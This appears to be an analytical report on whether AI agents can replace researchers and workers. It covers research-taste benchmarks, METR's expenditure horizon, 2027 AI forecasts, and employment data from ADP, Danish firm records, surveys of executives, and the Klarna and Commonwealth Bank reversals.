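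The models also didn't produce an original idea. An AI model sorted 540 of their submissions by how much they borrowed from published work, and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. It also found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But the human experts' submissions had no new components either, so the test can't show that the models lack an originality that people have. The test may be too short for anyone to invent something.

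The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest first measured how much a result varied when they ran the same experiment twice, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In a real laboratory, this could lead a team to spend months building on a result that was only noise.

Jaffe and Sherburn set the research problems themselves, so TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. A different suite, which Anthropic calls TASTE, comes closer by having a model choose between two proposals for AI safety research. The model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Agreement with experts is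 an imperfect standard, since they may be wrong about which project would have worked. Fable 5 is older than the model that did best on TasteVal.

### How much research a budget buys

A research manager with money to spend has to decide whether to put it into agents or people. METR's *expenditure horizon*, proposed in 2026, is the budget at which the two buy the same amount of improvement. Suppose the aim is to shorten the time it takes to train a model:

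| Budget | Agent's reduction in training time | Researcher's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 4% |
| $3,000 | 14% | 14% |
| $10,000 | 16% | 25% |

In this example, the agent quickly finds the easy improvements and then stalls, while the researcher starts slowly but keeps making progress. The manager should therefore pay for the agent if the budget is below $3,000 and for the researcher if it is above that. This threshold is the agent's expenditure horizon. If a person is the better buy at every budget, the horizon is $0.

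METR first tried this with NanoGPT, a small open language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The horizons of models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from $0 to $3,300. Jaffe and Sherburn use $119 an hour for an expert's salary, so $3,300 pays for less than 28 hours of work. These agents could therefore compete with a researcher for a few days at most.

The best agents have probably passed that level on short, well-scored problems. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 used computing more efficiently than the best expert and cost about a thirtieth of what the experts cost on average. If that advantage also holds for its final results, its expenditure horizon on those tasks would be above $9,000. The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't measure a trend.

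An expenditure horizon fits an employer's decision better than a time horizon does, because it includes the price and counts partial progress. But it applies only to work where the amount of improvement can be measured. A manager can't use it, for example, to compare how well a person and an agent decide which of five projects to stop.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", drew a much stronger conclusion from the evidence of late 2026. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before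 2028.

The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. The group argues that such a company will reach its next models sooner, and that those models will speed up its research further. In the group's mathematical model, research progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run, multiplied by how well it chooses them (its research taste). Better taste therefore has the same effect as more chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into this model, the probability that improvements in taste alone could sustain ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as it does on eight small tasks.

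The people building these systems take the possibility seriously. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that on the weekend OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He would be unlikely to ask for limits on his own company's work if he thought the speed-up was only marketing.

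### Why a speed-up is not a replacement

Agents can make research much faster without being able to replace any single researcher. Suppose AI caused all of Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration, AI did its share of the work instantly, and progress depended only on researchers' hours. AI would then have taken over 1 − 1/1.9, or about 47%, of those hours. They could be spread across everyone's job, with each researcher still doing the rest of the work, which agents can't do.

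Agents could also replace most of a company's researchers without changing the pace of progress much, if that pace depends mainly on how many experiments the company's chips can run. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. Even an accurate estimate of the speed-up therefore can't show how many researchers a company still needs.

METR's estimate also concerns improvement on well-specified tasks, like those in benchmarks. Agents are particularly good at raising scores that a program can compute, so a company that uses them may improve faster on its benchmarks than in research that no benchmark covers. The AI Futures Project could answer that gains on well-specified work have repeatedly spread to messier work. Agents' progress on freelance projects and simulated workdays supports this, but it doesn't show how long they will take to get better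 at choosing a research direction, where mistakes may take months to appear.

These objections matter less for a safety policy than for a worker. If AI progress doubles in speed, governments have half as long to prepare, whether or not anyone at Anthropic has lost a job. Anthropic therefore made its threshold a better warning of danger by basing it on the pace of AI progress instead of on whether a model could replace a junior researcher. The change also made the company's verdict less informative about jobs, since a model could cross the new threshold by being a very good assistant, without replacing anyone.

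A company could test directly whether a model can replace its researchers. It could leave a few junior posts empty for six months and give the work to agents, while filling similar posts on other teams with people. Managers would record how much of their own time each arrangement took, and researchers from elsewhere in the company would judge the results without knowing which teams had used agents. This would cost far less than training a new model and provide much better evidence than asking 18 employees for their opinion.

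## Do employment data show whether the tests are right?

If agents can take over whole roles, payroll data should eventually show it, whatever the agents score on tests. Many employers are already leaving junior posts empty, but there is no comparison group and no one is judging the results. So far the measured effects are small and fall mostly on young people trying to enter occupations where AI is useful.

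### What replacement would look like

If agents reached replacement level in bookkeeping next January, wholesalers would probably first stop advertising for clerks, since it is easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss somebody. The number of clerks would then fall in every age group, because an agent that can do the whole job can also replace a clerk with 20 years' experience. The number would fall most at companies that use agents, and those companies would still pay their invoices on time.

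A very good assistant would produce some of the same signs. If it let two clerks do the work of three, wholesalers would also hire fewer clerks, as in the example of the team of ten. Companies that keep their books in order without any clerks would be a better sign of replacement.

Even if agents are replacing workers, the effect could take years to appear in employment data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25.0% of US workplaces use AI in some part of their business, which could mean only drafting emails. If a quarter of employers gave all their bookkeeping to agents, they might dismiss nobody and simply stop replacing clerks who left. With one clerk in five leaving each year, the total number of clerks would fall by only 5% in the first year (0.25 × 0.2), and a weak economy could easily cause a fall of that size.

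Layoffs may also come late and all at once. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The US is not in a downturn, and unemployment fell to 4.03% in November (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*).

New demand can hide replacement altogether, if lower prices bring in enough extra work to keep every clerk employed.

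### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an effect comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, mainly using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up. They compared employment with its level in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

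Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by 4% even in the most exposed group.

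The gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, and base pay hardly changed.

Critics have proposed several other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and remote work may make firms less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed groups again after adjusting for each one. This analysis uses firms that they could follow since 2018:

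| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this measure, though it is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Remote work also explains little, since the gap appears even among jobs that people can't do from home, including bookkeeping clerk and receptionist. But Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings instead of payrolls, found that remote work accounts for much of the pattern.

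Differences in education are the hardest objection to answer, because adjusting for them halves the gap. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted gap is the better estimate. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so it may affect these jobs because they require education. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate.

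ADP's sample, which contains few very small firms and too many exposed occupations, may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose figure is compatible with no gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

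The timing also fits poorly with the idea that agents are replacing young workers. The gap began to open when the best models had time horizons of minutes. It grew by about 0.47 points a month until July 2025, when it reached 15%, and then by about 0.36 points a month to reach 19% by June 2026. Agents improved a lot during that slower growth. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. If agents' ability to do whole projects were driving the gap, it would probably have widened faster, unless employers take more than a year to respond. Ordinary chatbots, expectations about future AI, or causes unrelated to AI fit the timing better.

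### Delegated and assisted work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people do with Claude. Anthropic sorts this use into work that people delegate to the model and work that they do with its help. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each additional standard deviation of delegated use in an occupation. Assisted use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster in occupations with more assisted use.

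This is better evidence of substitution than exposure alone, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office hiring would follow the way people use Claude. But it depends on matching conversations to occupations, which is difficult. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared task-level data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot with its own survey of workers. No two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations counted as editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to shorten a contract is practicing law, but the software that classifies the conversation usually can't identify the user as a lawyer.

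In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) reported no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations. Their measure, observed exposure, covers tasks that AI could speed up and that people already automate at work, according to Cottrill Research's *New Measures for Examining AI’s Impact on Labor Markets*. They also found a 14% relative decline in young people's hiring into exposed jobs, but called it barely statistically significant.

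### Fewer jobs than expected

A broader estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. They estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

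Employment actually fell by 700,000, but the 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Berger also estimates that the US labor force grew by only 337,000 in the past year, compared with more than a million the year before. Employment may therefore be below its pre-pandemic trend partly because the labor force grew more slowly.

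Other national data show less sign that AI is affecting employment. In August 2025, the US think tank EIG (2025) found unemployment rising faster among the workers least exposed to AI than among the most exposed. Two months later, Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign that exposure was related to changes in employment. These results are over a year old, but Federal Reserve economists using data up to about June 2026 judged the effects on the labor market so far to be small and somewhat mixed (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

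There are some signs of job losses as well as slower hiring. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* cites Californian data in which unemployment claims rose among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, worked in San Francisco or worked in the technology sector. The people who compiled the data caution that other changes in the economy could explain the rise.

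### What employers report

Exposure studies infer the effect of AI from the type of job, but researchers can also ask companies directly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In the March 2026 version of the paper, 69% of firms used AI, but more than 90% reported no effect on employment over the past three years, and 89% reported none on productivity.

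A later revision, which Orrell (2026) summarized in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* in October, puts the share of firms using AI at 78%. Executives still report that AI had almost no net effect on employment over the past three years. They think it added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over that period and expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years. More than 40% of firms expect AI to raise or lower their employment.

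A net effect near zero can hide job gains at some firms and losses at others, but the US Census Bureau's much larger survey suggests that few firms had seen either. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 2.3% of businesses surveyed in the winter of 2025–26 said they had increased employment because of AI over the previous six months, 2.0% said they had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were nearly the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

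Executives know whether they ordered layoffs, but they may not know that a department relied on its remaining staff and AI instead of replacing people who left. They also answer only for their own company. If the wholesaler loses customers to a competitor run mostly by agents and has to dismiss its clerk, its executives will probably attribute the dismissal to falling sales, not to AI.

Official Danish records avoid some of these problems because they show which firms use AI and every wage those firms pay. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below trend than at firms that had not adopted AI. The entire difference came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff and was due to reduced hiring, not layoffs.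 In exposed occupations, employment at the adopters was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

This is probably the strongest evidence that using AI reduces a firm's hiring, although a firm that expected a difficult few years might also have been quicker to try AI. It is not evidence of replacement-level agents. In 2023 the best model had a time horizon of about four minutes. These firms presumably bought better tools later, but they had already fallen 6% behind after two years. The effect was also too small to show up in Denmark's total employment.

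Employers elsewhere expect the same pattern. In the March version of their paper, Yotzov and colleagues reported that executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years. About two-thirds of the cut would come from hiring fewer people, according to Altiorem's summary, *Firm data on AI*. The clerk's occupation seems more at risk than most. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which reports another survey of US executives, found little sign of a fall in total employment but a decline in routine clerical roles.

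### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg points out that the count includes only announced layoffs, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model that is meant to include these, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

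The count can also be too high, because companies choose which reason to give for job cuts. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI, not because AI is doing their work. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks job cuts, said in April that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing the roles.

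His firm's monthly figures give good reason not to treat such announcements as a measure of what agents can do. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. Agents improved greatly over those five months, so a change in their capability can't explain the 97% fall.

AI has created work too. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few bookkeeping clerks could move into them, but they help keep total national employment steady.

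The case of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows how an employer can replace people before its AI is ready. In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents and scored as well as people on customer satisfaction. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered and that it was recruiting people again.

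Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The workers' union objected that call numbers were rising. The bank reversed the decision the following month and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs. Both companies used systems much weaker than today's agents, so the cases are weak evidence of which jobs an employer could replace now. But they show that a company's announcement that AI will replace workers doesn't prove that the AI can do their work.

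### Do exposure scores predict who uses AI?

If measures of what AI can do are a good guide to the labor market, they should at least predict where people use it. Bick and colleagues tested this in four rounds of a national US survey between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation, according to O\*NET, and asked which they did and which they used AI for. They then compared the answers with several published AI exposure scores.

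Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. The best score is therefore a useful guide, but the worst is nearly useless, so a study's conclusion may depend on which one it uses. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* says the choice of score may also affect the results of employment studies. It adds that exposed occupations also differ in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic and how much they rely on immigrant workers.

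Clerks were one of the main exceptions. They used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because they have less experience with new technology or because their employers restrict it to protect private data. Workers with more freedom to decide how they do their jobs often used AI more than predicted. The wholesaler's clerk may therefore keep doing work that an agent could do because nobody has given the agent access to the ledger.

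AI use also varies widely among people with the same job. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Among individual tasks, fewer than 3% are done with AI by at least half of the workers who do them. If an agent were clearly better and cheaper than a person at a task, most people doing that task would probably use AI eventually.

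However, exposure scores estimate what AI could help with rather than measure how agents perform on tests. A direct check on the tests would compare test scores with employment. GDPval covers 44 occupations, so researchers could see whether employment later fell most in those where agents won most often. But with only 30 tasks per occupation, each win rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and the occupations differ in many other ways.

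Freelance work would be a better place to look. A client who buys logos can switch to an agent the same day, without dismissing anyone or waiting for someone to leave. If the Remote Labor Index is a good measure, job postings on Upwork should fall first in the categories where agents complete the most projects, unless lower prices attract enough new clients.

### What the data can settle

Employment data can show whether employers are replacing people with AI, but not whether they could. The wholesaler might keep its clerk even if an agent could do everything she does, because its auditor wants a named person to approve payments, the agent costs more, or the finance manager doesn't trust it yet. Small employment effects are therefore evidence against the claim that agents are already replacing workers on a large scale, but they don't prove that agents can't do the work.

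A layoff doesn't prove that AI can do the job, since the company may be wrong about its AI or may have needed to cut costs anyway. The evidence becomes stronger the longer the company manages without the people it dismissed. If a wholesaler went a year without a clerk, paid the same number of invoices, made no more errors than before and didn't shift the work to the finance manager, its agent would have met the standard for replacement in that job.

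Statistical agencies could collect this kind of evidence. The Census Bureau has asked businesses how AI affected their total employment. It could also ask whether they have eliminated a position and given all its duties to AI, how many hours other staff now spend on those duties, and whether they reopened the position within a year.
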